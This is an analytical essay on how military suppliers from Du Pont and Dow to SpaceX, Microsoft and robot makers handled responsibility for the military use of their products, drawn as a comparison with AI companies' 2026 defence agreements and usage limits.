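Du Pont started making explosives in Delaware in 1802. It produced 40% of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in the First World War, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Between 1914 and 1918 the company filled orders worth $1.245 billion, compared with total business of $36 million in 1913 (*Sales of Munitions*, Otago Daily Times, 1934). Its wartime orders averaged $249 million a year, about seven times the 1913 figure. After the war, critics called Du Pont and firms like it "merchants of death".

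Many Americans suspected that arms makers had helped push the country into World War I. A Senate committee led by Gerald Nye of North Dakota investigated from 1934 to 1936, holding 93 hearings and questioning more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

When facing blame, the du Ponts described munitions as a sideline, but they also claimed credit for a decisive role in the war. Three du Pont brothers and a cousin came to testify with a booklet on the company's position. Time's *The Congress* reported that military and sporting explosives then ranked only tenth among the company's money-making lines. But Irénée du Pont, the vice chairman, told the senators that France would have lost the war without his company's powder, and that Germany would then have conquered England. When a senator asked whether he thought the du Ponts had kept the United States from becoming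 a German province, he replied that they "had much to do with it".

The Nye Committee (1936) found that nearly all the American companies it investigated had at times won foreign orders by what amounted to bribery. It found no record of any munitions company supporting a proposal to limit armaments, and several had fought such proposals. The committee did not find, however, that arms makers alone had started wars. Du Pont left decisions about war to governments, but its representatives had lobbied against arms embargoes.

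By then Du Pont did not depend financially on the state. The committee listed it among suppliers that mainly made civilian goods, and by 1939 military explosives made up less than 2% of its sales, according to Time. The War Department was arguably the more dependent of the two. It encouraged munitions firms to sell modern equipment abroad so that they would still be in business for the next war. The committee's report quotes a general who thought keeping Du Pont in the propellant business mattered far more than protecting manufacturing secrets.

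### Plutonium for a dollar

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, asked Du Pont to design, build and operate the plants that would make plutonium. He said that no other company could do it and that the outcome of the war might depend on Du Pont's answer. According to OSTI, Du Pont hesitated for practical reasons. The physics was far outside its experience, it was short of engineers, and it had concluded from its own review that the odds of regular production in 1945 were poor.

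Groves assured Du Pont that President Roosevelt considered the Manhattan Project extremely important. Crawford Greenewalt, a Du Pont research director who later became the company's president, recalled, "It became a question of patriotic duty to do it, so we did," according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

The government agreed to pay all of Du Pont's costs plus a fee of one dollar. It also kept the patents and promised to cover any losses or liabilities. Du Pont's leaders refused a profit because they feared new accusations of war profiteering.

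Senators had attacked Du Pont in the 1930s for making money from war, so this time it accepted only a dollar fee. The fee addressed that accusation but not what the bomb would do to a city. Groves thought nobody else could do the work, which gave Du Pont a strong bargaining position, and it used this to insist on complete control over building and running the plants. Nothing in OSTI's history suggests that it asked for a say in how the government would use the plutonium.

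Du Pont's case also shows that a supplier could once leave a weapons programme without much trouble. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find another operator for the Hanford plant in Washington state. The secretary of war pleaded with Du Pont to stay, but it politely declined, and General Electric took over. There is no sign that the government punished Du Pont, and in 1950 it asked the company to build the next generation of reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina.

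Greenewalt, by now Du Pont's president, wanted a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security, which would make the government clearly responsible for the decision. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that he told Du Pont's 122,000 stockholders about "new production facilities for atomic materials". Time called the site the hydrogen bomb plant. The fee was again a dollar, this time every year, and the American Institute of Physics writes that the arrangement was meant to protect Du Pont from the old "Merchant of Death" criticism. Du Pont ran the site until 1989.

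### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow is the closest precedent for a company with a civilian brand that has to defend a small military product. Households knew the company, if at all, for Saran Wrap, a plastic food wrap. In 1965 the Air Force wanted a new kind of napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns. The formula needed polystyrene, a plastic Dow made in large quantities, so the Air Force asked Dow to bid.

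Dow's president, Herbert "Ted" Doan, set out the company's position in a 1967 statement (Doan, in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*). Napalm had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than 0.5% of sales, and all government business came to less than 5%. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth a similar share of its revenue in early March 2026. Time's *Students* reported that about 100 of Dow's 35,000 employees worked on napalm. *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* (Contakes and Jashinsky, 2016) puts the number at ten and adds that none of Dow's three top executives knew about the operation when the protests began.

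Dow gave two different accounts of its responsibility. Its chairman, Carl Gerstacker, said the company was "a supplier of goods to the defense department and not a policy maker", and that "simple good citizenship" required it to supply what the military needed. Critics thought this sounded like the plea German industrialists made after the Second World War, that they were following orders. Some critics thought a company was even more to blame than a soldier. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that a firm is free to turn down an order, which is only a business opportunity for it.

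Doan went further, writing that "we as a company have made a moral judgment" on the government's long-range goals and supported them. He argued that the American government, unlike Hitler's, was still responsive to its people, and said Dow would stop supporting it if despotic leaders took over. He said the company was willing to "stand judgment" if history proved it wrong. This is a much better answer than Gerstacker's, because he accepts that supplying a war is a choice. It also resembles OpenAI's argument that governments accountable to the public should make decisions about force.

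Doan was less lofty with student editors who visited Dow in 1968. "Frankly, we're trying to make a buck," he told them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The World of Dow* (1968). The profit motive irritated the editor who wrote the article less than Dow's apparent belief that anything was all right as long as the company was willing to talk about it.

### What Dow could find out

Protesters said that the military was using napalm indiscriminately on Vietnamese civilians. Dow could not observe this for itself, so it relied on a letter from the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, who denied the charge, and on doctors who had seen few or no napalm burns in Vietnamese hospitals. In 1967 the board spent two days on the moral questions and decided to keep making napalm. Two years later, Doan told protesters that he would try to get Dow out of the contract if they could prove that napalm was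 being used mainly on civilians. At least one of the protesters privately wondered what evidence would convince him.

Contakes and Jashinsky think Dow took the charges seriously but asked the wrong question. American rules of engagement allowed attacks on villagers who had neither moved to designated settlements nor tried to drive out the Viet Cong. An attack could therefore comply with the rules and still kill people who had done no fighting. Dow did not press the government on these rules, partly because company policy was to stay out of military affairs. An AI company that accepts any lawful use could easily make the same mistake if it asks whether its customer followed the rules but not what the rules allow.

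Louis Fieser, the Harvard chemist who invented napalm, later said that he had not thought about its use against civilians, and in 1973 he asked why an investigator should have to "rule on the uses". Contakes and Jashinsky reject this defence. Fieser had helped drive a wartime project to burn Japanese cities by releasing bats that carried small incendiary bombs, and it is hard for a developer to claim ignorance of a use after adapting the product to it.

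### Protesters, shareholders and the end of the contract

Students mostly targeted Dow's recruiters. At Harvard, 250 students barricaded one of the company's laboratory directors in a conference room for seven hours. *E.N. (Ned) Brandt* (Brandt and Bohning, 1992), an oral history of Dow's public relations director, records 226 major campus disturbances over three years. Brandt's department sent out press kits and published an internal bulletin called Napalm News. Recruiters who feared trouble often checked into motels as "Robert Miller".

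The protests damaged Dow's name but did not stop it from hiring. Its recruiters interviewed 9,595 students between September and March of one protest season, 900 more than the year before, according to Time's *Employment*. Brandt recalled that 38% of the public had heard of Dow before the protests and well over 90% three years later, mostly because of napalm.

The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a group of doctors, received a few Dow shares as a gift. In March 1968 it proposed that the company sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they would not use it on people, which was essentially a usage policy for a weapon. When Dow objected, the doctors asked instead for a simple ban on making napalm, and noted that the ban would be subject to the Defense Production Act. Dow refused to put either version to its shareholders. Its lawyers argued that choosing products and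 customers was ordinary business and that the doctors were pursuing a political cause.

The federal appeals court in Washington was not persuaded. In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Tamm (1970) pointed out that Dow's managers had repeatedly said they made napalm "not because of business considerations, but in spite of them". If the decision was moral rather than commercial, he saw no reason why managers should be better qualified to make it than the company's shareholders. The court sent the case back to the commission for a better explanation. Dow then let the shareholders vote, and fewer than 3% supported the doctors. In 1972 the Supreme Court declared the dispute moot in an opinion by Marshall.

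By then Dow no longer made napalm. Its contract had expired in May 1969, so quietly that students at Notre Dame locked up a recruiter months later to protest against the product, as Time's *Corporations* reported. It is unclear whether Dow wanted to lose the contract. Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a local newspaper article, says the company gave it up because of the bad publicity. Contakes and Jashinsky mention rumours that Dow deliberately made an uncompetitive bid, but say its official history provides no evidence of this. An official history might leave this out even if it were true.

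The military easily found another supplier. That October a California firm, American Electric, won a $9.2 million contract for napalm-filled firebombs, according to a list in Science for the People's *Who Are the Mad Bombers?*. As with Google and Project Maven, the protest may have changed what one company did, but the military still got what it wanted.

### When "ethics" came to mean honest billing

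In the 1980s Americans were again angry with defence contractors, this time over their bills. Newspapers reported that the Pentagon had paid $435 for a hammer and $640 for a toilet seat, though some of these prices partly resulted from accounting rules that spread overhead costs evenly over cheap and expensive items. General Dynamics had charged the government for boarding an executive's dog. In 1985 General Electric pleaded guilty to defrauding the Air Force with false time cards on a missile contract.

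That July President Reagan appointed a commission on defence management under David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and former deputy secretary of defence. A survey for the commission found that Americans thought almost half the defence budget went on waste and fraud. The commission's final report, *A Quest for Excellence* (1986), recommended both better government auditing and self-policing by contractors.

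Thirty-two large contractors responded in 1986 with the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct. Each promised to:

- have a written code of business ethics
- train its employees to follow the code
- let them report violations without fear of retribution
- monitor its compliance with procurement law and disclose violations voluntarily
- share good practice with the other companies
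- account publicly for how it kept these promises

None of these promises concerns what weapons do, who buys them or whether a company should refuse an order. An engineer could use the new hotline to report a colleague for charging hours to the wrong project, but the principles offered no obvious help to an engineer who objected to the project itself.

This was a reasonable response to the scandals, since the contractors had been accused of fraud. The promises were also fairly easy to check, unlike most public principles on AI. But they did not end corruption. In 1988 the public learned of Operation Ill Wind, an investigation of bribery and leaked bidding information that led to more than 60 prosecutions and involved some of the country's largest contractors.

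Even so, the government adopted much of this approach. The 1991 federal sentencing guidelines offered lower fines to companies with effective compliance programmes. Since 2008, procurement rules for most large contracts have required companies to have a code of ethics and disclose certain crimes. Those rules do not automatically cover the "other transaction" agreements that the AI companies signed in 2025. "Ethics" in a defence firm came to mean a department that teaches employees to record their hours properly, refuse gifts and report fraud.

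A lawful-use clause fits this idea of ethics, in which a supplier that bills honestly and obeys the law has done everything required of it and the customer is responsible for the rest. Anthropic's two limits were unusual by this standard because they applied to the customer's conduct.

### The Boyle test

The law also protects contractors from some liability for dangerous products. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, arguing among other things that water pressure had held the escape hatch shut because it opened outwards. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

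The Supreme Court heard the case as *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) and ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can show three things:

1. The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not.

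Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, and that the government should make them. He argued that if contractors had to pay for the results, they would refuse such designs or raise their prices. The third condition exists because a contractor might otherwise keep quiet about a risk to protect itself. The dissenters objected that Congress had never passed such a defence, though contractors had asked for one.

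Veterans who blamed their illnesses on Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, sued Dow and the herbicide's other makers. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York accepted the companies' defence under this rule.

### Could a general-purpose model meet it?

An ordinary commercial model would probably fail the first part of the test. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders, by model number, stock helicopters that happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has no real interest in that feature, he wrote, so the manufacturer gets no protection. A department that buys the standard version of a chatbot is in much the same position. A lawful-use clause doesn't help, because it specifies only what the customer may do with the model, not how to build it.

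The government contractor defense is more likely to protect the maker of a government model, at least for features that officials actually considered. If a contract required a model to refuse almost nothing, as in the wording OpenAI says it rejected, and the model helped a soldier do something dangerous, the company could say the government chose that feature. That argument would be harder to make if the model invented a fact in an intelligence summary, because nobody specified that. In the Agent Orange case, the court held that the government can also approve a design by reordering a product whose defects it already knows. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before operational use, so if it found a weakness and deployed the model anyway, a court might treat that as approval.

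The second part is hard to apply to a technology whose behaviour is statistical. A hatch either matches the drawing or doesn't, but a model that gives a fatal wrong answer may still conform to a specification that requires it to answer 95% of test questions correctly. If the contract only requires the model to be "reliable", it is hard to tell what would count as conforming.

AI companies should find the third part of the test easiest to meet, because they publish a good deal about what can go wrong with their models. Amodei's statement that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons is the kind of warning that would help a company meet it. A general notice that models make mistakes might not be enough if the company knew of a specific fault, such as a tendency to misread one kind of map.

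So a company that sells a standard model under a lawful-use clause gives up control over how the model is used without clearly gaining Boyle's protection. But it may not need that protection against claims by people abroad. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and some of the families sued the government and the makers of the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court in California dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the makers owed no duty of care to people at whom the military directs force in combat, even by mistake. Relatives of the children killed in Minab would probably face the same obstacle if they sued an AI company.

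### What arms companies report about themselves

Large arms companies now publish reports on their social responsibility, as most large companies do. In *Assessing Arms Makers' Corporate Social Responsibility* (2007), the philosopher Edmund Byrne judged the American arms industry on the environment, social equity, profitability and its use of political power, and concluded that it failed on all four. He also rejected the defence that arms makers merely serve the state, because many have enough political influence to shape what the state wants. The Nye Committee had reached a similar conclusion. Byrne's article is an argument about the industry and does not systematically compare company reports.

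The campaigning organisation Transparency International assessed 129 companies individually for its first index of anti-corruption measures in the defence industry (2012). It found that about two-thirds gave too little public evidence of how they prevent corruption. The index measures what companies disclose, not how honest they are. One would expect defence firms to report more fully on corruption than on any other subject, since they have had codes and compliance departments for decades.

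For *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019), Amnesty International asked 22 arms companies in 11 countries how they assess the risk that customers will use their products to violate human rights. Eight replied, and in Amnesty's view none of them adequately explained how they meet their responsibilities. Many said that governments assess this risk when they license exports, which is much the same answer Gerstacker gave in the 1960s. The evidence is limited, since few companies replied and Amnesty wants tighter controls on the arms trade.

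### Where the parallel with AI companies holds

| Case | Who decides on use | What "responsibility" covers | Dependence on the state | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du Pont, munitions, 1930s | Governments, which it also lobbied | Supplying allies; fair dealing | Low in peacetime | Some orders |
| Du Pont, plutonium, 1942–46 | The president | Doing the job without profit | Low | None apparent when it left |
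| Dow, napalm, 1965–69 | The government, if democratic | Supporting soldiers; a moral judgement on the war's aims | Under 5% of sales | A small contract, perhaps some goodwill |
| Large contractors after 1986 | The government | Honest billing and compliance | High | Potentially most of the business |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 2026 | The government, within the law or a few stated limits | Preventing catastrophe and misuse; obeying the law | Low | The contract and, for Anthropic, exclusion and threats to its other business |

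The companies' accounts of who decides have changed little. Du Pont, Dow and OpenAI all left the final decision to an elected government, though Dow also explained when it would stop doing so. Dow and Anthropic each had to trust the customer's word about what happened after delivery.

Frontier AI companies differ from the large arms makers because most of their money comes from civilian customers. Lockheed sold $1.5 billion of equipment to the Pentagon in a year when Dow sold it about $5 million of napalm, and a company like Lockheed can hardly turn away its main customer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, like Dow, can afford to lose a military contract and are exposed to boycotts. But Dow could drop napalm without affecting the rest of its business because napalm had little to do with its other products, whereas an AI company sells the military a version of its main product.

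The penalty for refusing has also changed. Du Pont left Hanford and Dow stopped making napalm without any known retaliation. Neither faced anything like Anthropic's exclusion, so their examples may lead a company today to underestimate the risk of refusing.

AI companies differ most from earlier military suppliers in what they say about their own product. The Nye Committee found no munitions company that had supported limits on armaments, and Dow never described its plastics as a threat to civilisation. Anthropic and OpenAI publish warnings that their models could help someone make a biological weapon or strengthen a dictatorship, and both support some regulation. These warnings are to their credit, but they also raise the standard for judging what the companies do. Contakes and Jashinsky hold people responsible for the harms they could have anticipated, and Dow's leaders could say that they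 had looked for evidence of civilian burns and found little. A company that has published a warning about a danger before selling to an army will find it much harder to say that it did not foresee the harm.

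## Technology firms with civilian products and military buyers

SpaceX, Microsoft and several robot makers have had to decide whether to limit what armies do with a general-purpose product. Their power to enforce a limit depended heavily on whether they still ran the product after selling it. Dow lost control of its napalm once the Air Force had it, but SpaceX, which sells satellite internet access, can cut off an army's connection during a battle and apparently did so in 2022.

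### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX began supplying Starlink, its satellite internet service, to Ukraine shortly after the Russian invasion of February 2022, without having worked out what the Ukrainian army might do with it. "We didn't think about it," SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told reporters a year later, according to SpaceNews. By then, Ukraine was reportedly using Starlink to control attack drones. Shotwell said that military communications were acceptable, but that SpaceX had never intended the service for "offensive purposes" and that the ordinary customer agreement limited such use. The company had also taken steps to prevent offensive use, but she would not describe them.

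SpaceX did not apply its stance against Starlink's "weaponization" to every army. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) pointed out that the US Army had been using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets faster.

In September 2022, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet because he feared a major war. The Ukrainians had thought they already had coverage all the way to Crimea. The best-known account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, wrongly said that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage to stop the attack. Isaacson soon corrected this to the account above, as Snopes (2023) reports. In a further correction quoted by Fortune (2023), Isaacson said he had also mistakenly thought that Musk first decided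 on the coverage policy that night. Musk has since said Crimea had no coverage because of American sanctions.

The evidence that Musk cut coverage elsewhere is stronger. In July 2025 Reuters reported that around 30 September 2022 he told a senior engineer to shut off coverage in an area that included parts of Kherson, where Ukraine was counterattacking. The report, which Daily Asian Age reposted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), relied on three people familiar with the order. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though they later retook the town.

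SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not specify any error. Zadorozhnyy notes in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* that Musk had promised four months earlier that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals". The sources are anonymous, but people at both ends of the connection described the outage, so the report is probably right.

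Declining to extend a service to Crimea is much like declining a sale, but shutting it off over Kherson, with no warning to the soldiers who depended on it, is closer to intervening in the fighting. Under Amodei's distinction, the first decision would be a limit on areas of use and the second would be control over operations.

SpaceX is not known to have lost any government business by refusing the Crimea request. Copp (2023) reports in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that the company had no military contract for the service at the time, and that the episode led officials to ask whether future contracts should be more explicit. By then the Pentagon was already a customer. On 1 June 2023 it confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine, but withheld the price and terms (Defense News, 2023). Shotwell herself had asked for Pentagon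 funding the previous year.

### A separate service for the military

In September 2023 Musk wrote that Starlink "needs to be a civilian network", while the US government would own a second service, Starshield, and the Department of Defense would control it (Science Times, *Elon Musk Says Starlink Will Be ‘Civilian Network,’ Starshield for Government Entities*, 2023). Under this arrangement, the civilian product could keep its restrictions and the state would take responsibility for the military one. Anthropic similarly has separate terms for Claude Gov, but it kept two bans.

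*Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes terms under which Starlink's civilian service is not meant for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Musk describes the rule more loosely, as limiting the service to "civilian or defensive use". Using Starlink on a drone that shoots down other drones would break the written rule but not Musk's version.

In 2026 the US military put commercial Starlink terminals on LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, and used the drones in the Iran war. Musk called this a breach of the terms of service and blamed the manufacturer, SpektreWorks. But according to a Reuters report summarised in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says America’s Kamikaze Drones Used the Wrong Starlink Subscription*, SpaceX executives asked the Pentagon to raise its payment from $5,000 per terminal to closer to $25,000, and the Pentagon eventually agreed to pay more.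 A Pentagon spokesman denied any dispute. If Reuters is right, SpaceX was willing to accept a higher fee from its own government for a use that its terms exclude.

In July 2026 Ukraine was still seeking permission for Starlink-guided strikes inside Russia, and President Volodymyr Zelensky asked President Trump to help persuade Musk to grant it, according to Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) in *Moscow views SpaceX’s Starlink as a grave threat*. Musk already allowed the service in Russian-occupied Ukraine. A month later Meduza's *FT* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Musk was willing to extend it to Russian territory. Lrytas' *E. Muskas neprieštarautų „Starlink“ naudojimui smūgiams Rusijos teritorijoje* (2026) added that he wanted the White House to make the final decision.

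### Who slowed Starshield down?

In October 2026 it became clear that Musk's division of labour had not settled who was in charge. Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connection above 100 miles an hour, which made them much less useful for catching fast Russian attack drones. Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) say the speed restrictions lasted from 13 to 24 October, and that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that time.

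Accounts differ on who was behind the limit on Ukraine's use of Starshield. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was its decision. Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its own terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said no White House official ordered the limit, but The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two American officials and a Western one told Reuters the order did come from there. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cannot use Starlink for long-range strikes on Russia* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that Musk initiated the limit himself.

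The evidence favours the White House's account, at least for October. According to Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, CNN later reported that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately given lawmakers the same account. When Zelensky complained of new restrictions in November, SpaceX denied changing anything.

The name "Starshield" may cause part of the confusion. Musk says Starshield has its own satellites, but Representative Jim Himes, the incoming chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, says the service in Ukraine runs over the commercial Starlink network. Both could be true if the name covers government satellites and also government subscriptions to Starlink. With a subscription, the government may have the right to make decisions about the service while SpaceX's engineers still operate it.

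Himes threatened to restrict funding for SpaceX systems, writing that his committee could not pay for "government systems that the government will not fully control". Congress had imposed no restriction by late November, and it would find one hard to sustain because SpaceX is harder to replace than Anthropic ever was. The US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor, but the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch programme in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). During a quarrel with Trump that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat.

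In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), a group of House members from Silicon Valley argued that either a contractor had made a life-and-death decision alone or the president had cut an ally's communications, and that the two possibilities were equally worrying. In the second case, handing control to the state would have produced the outcome people feared from Musk.

### Microsoft and the army headset

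Microsoft's first big dispute of this kind concerned HoloLens, a headset that projects digital images over what the wearer sees. In November 2018 the company won a US Army contract worth up to $479 million to adapt the headset for training and combat. The army listed greater "lethality" among its aims.

In February 2019 more than 100 employees, out of a workforce of over 130,000, signed a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract. They wanted the company to stop developing weapons technology, publish a policy saying so, and appoint an outside ethics board. They also complained that engineers who had helped build HoloLens for architects and surgeons later found that it would become part of a weapon.

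Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Its president, Brad Smith, had taken the same position in 2018, adding that Microsoft would contribute to the public debate on military AI and help employees who objected to such work move to another job. In this sense, Microsoft is responsible for being a good citizen and a considerate employer, while the army decides how to use the headset.

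The protest letter did not stop the programme, and the headset's faults did far more to limit its military use. In 2021 the army announced a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The headset did badly in testing, where soldiers reported headaches and nausea, and Congress cut its funding. In 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a defence technology company.

Nadella's answer is more consistent than SpaceX's position, but it gives Microsoft no basis for refusing anything a democratic government wants, so a firm that followed it would have no reason to set red lines.

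### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Six years later Microsoft did withhold some technology from a democracy's army. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amnesty International describes a system that collected and analysed millions of calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

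In May 2025, after an earlier review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained to staff how the second investigation worked. Microsoft did not read the unit's files, because it promises customers privacy. It searched its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found support for parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had "information we could not access".

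Microsoft's decision was easier because its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could enforce a contract without announcing a new policy towards Israel. The surveillance may well have been lawful under Israeli law, so if Microsoft had signed an "any lawful use" clause, it would probably have had no grounds to act.

It also mattered that the customer was foreign. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but could not exclude Microsoft from American government work or frighten the company's customers in the United States. Nadella's promise in 2019 concerned institutions "we have elected", which Americans could read as excluding the Israeli army. Smith's explanation took quite a different tone, saying that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and that "we decide what products and services to offer". Microsoft has not had to show whether it would tell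 the Pentagon the same.

Microsoft might never have found out without the press reports. It needed someone with knowledge of the programme to talk to journalists, and the journalists to publish enough for it to know where to look in its records. The cut-off may not have stopped the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data within days of the first article, weeks before the cut-off, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli defence ministry, and in October Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter asking it to suspend everything that contributed to abuses.

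### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company. Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. Companies mostly use it to inspect industrial sites.

The signatories promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. Their promises about customers were weaker. They would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

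Boston Dynamics' pledge not to arm its robots still allows sales to armies. French military cadets tested its robot Spot as a scout in 2021, and the company defended using robots to keep soldiers out of danger. Its early research had depended on DARPA money, but by 2022 it belonged to the carmaker Hyundai and had plenty of civilian customers, so it had fairly little to lose by giving up armed robots. A competitor, Ghost Robotics, was willing to serve the market for them. In 2021 its chief executive said the company would not tell government customers how to use its robots, which comes close to an "any lawful use" policy.

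There is no public evidence that Boston Dynamics has since armed a robot or helped anyone else do so. But in 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that the specialist press identified as a Unitree model, and in 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with a rifle-carrying robot that also looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military.

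Unitree's denial may be true, since its robots are cheap and widely available, and an army can buy one through a dealer and bolt a weapon to it. That would not break Unitree's promise, which covers only its own conduct and so does little to stop others from arming its robots. The pledge also has no inspectors and no penalty for a signatory that breaks it.

### Running a service and handing over a product

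The table compares the cases on the same questions as the older war suppliers.

| Case | Who decided on use | What responsibility covered | Dependence on the state | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 2022–23 | SpaceX, often Musk personally | Communications and defence, not attacks | Considerable, through launches | None apparent; a contract followed |
| Starshield, 2026 | The US government, according to Musk | Providing what the government controls | About a fifth of SpaceX's business | Untested |
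| Microsoft headset, 2019 | The elected government | Public debate, and transfers for staff who object | Low | The contract and later orders |
| Microsoft cloud, 2025 | Microsoft, under existing terms | No mass surveillance; customers' privacy | Low | Some Israeli business |
| Robot makers, 2022 | The customer, except on weapons | Not arming robots or helping others to | Low by 2022 | Sales of armed robots |

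The robot makers had the clearest prohibition in the table but the least power to enforce it. A manufacturer may learn of a breach only when it sees a video. It can then refuse repairs, spare parts, software updates and further orders, which hurts a customer that needs years of support but has little effect on one that wants to use a cheap machine once.

SpaceX runs its network, so it can restrict a connection by location or speed, whatever the customer does with the terminal. This can affect a military user faster than a robot maker's refusal to do repairs. In February 2026 Russian troops lost the Starlink access they relied on. Zelensky said Ukraine took more than 300 square kilometres in the next three weeks, according to an article posted by Astrid, an Italian research foundation.

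Ordinary Starlink terminals over Ukraine have had a speed limit of 70 to 90 kilometres an hour since the winter of 2026, and none work in Russia, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky quoted in ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026). He argued that Ukraine therefore could not have used them for the longer-range strikes Musk complained about. But a speed cap matches the forbidden use only roughly, because SpaceX cannot tell from the network why a drone is moving fast. Any such cap also stops a fast drone that is protecting a city.

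Microsoft's cloud falls somewhere between the two. The company could switch the service off, but its privacy promise kept it from looking at what the customer had stored. It cut off the service 50 days after the first article. A promise of confidentiality or a classified network can prevent a firm from knowing when to cut off a service, even if it is able to do so.

Running the service makes enforcement possible, but the firm also needs to know how the service is being used and have the right to act on that information. Starshield shows that a company can run a system day to day after giving up that right. Governments have good reasons to want suppliers to give it up. If Reuters' account of Kherson is correct, one man disrupted an offensive because of his own fears about nuclear war, and no Ukrainian or American voter could hold him to account. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on vendors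 that disable or degrade AI systems is aimed at the same kind of power. A supplier that can reliably enforce its limits can also fail its customer at the worst moment. To satisfy both sides, a contract would have to specify very narrowly when the supplier may intervene.

### Which case each AI company resembles

With Claude Gov, Anthropic was closest to Boston Dynamics, because it had clear bans but no way to enforce them after delivery. The big difference was how the customer reacted. Nobody declared Boston Dynamics a security risk for refusing to arm its robots, perhaps because the Pentagon could buy from Ghost Robotics and did not already depend on Spot. Anthropic's commercial service is more like Azure, since Anthropic runs much of the service and can detect some misuse.

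OpenAI has tried to combine Microsoft's two positions. It argues, essentially as Nadella did in 2019, that elected governments should decide on force, and it intends its cloud and classifiers to give it the kind of power Microsoft used in 2025. But OpenAI's customer is its own government, and reporters are much less likely to learn what happens on a classified network than they were to learn about Unit 8200. SpaceX's handling of the LUCAS drones may be a better guide to what a company does when the Pentagon breaks its terms.

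Google's reported agreement is more like Starshield, because the company supplies the technology and the government has the final say over lawful uses. If something goes wrong, the company and the department may again each say publicly that the other made the decision. In 2018, Google acted more like the robot makers when it left Project Maven and promised not to build weapons.

Meta is in Unitree's position but has even less control, because anyone who has downloaded a Llama model can make unlimited copies, and these need no spare parts that Meta could withhold. Meta will probably learn of any breach of its licence from news reports.

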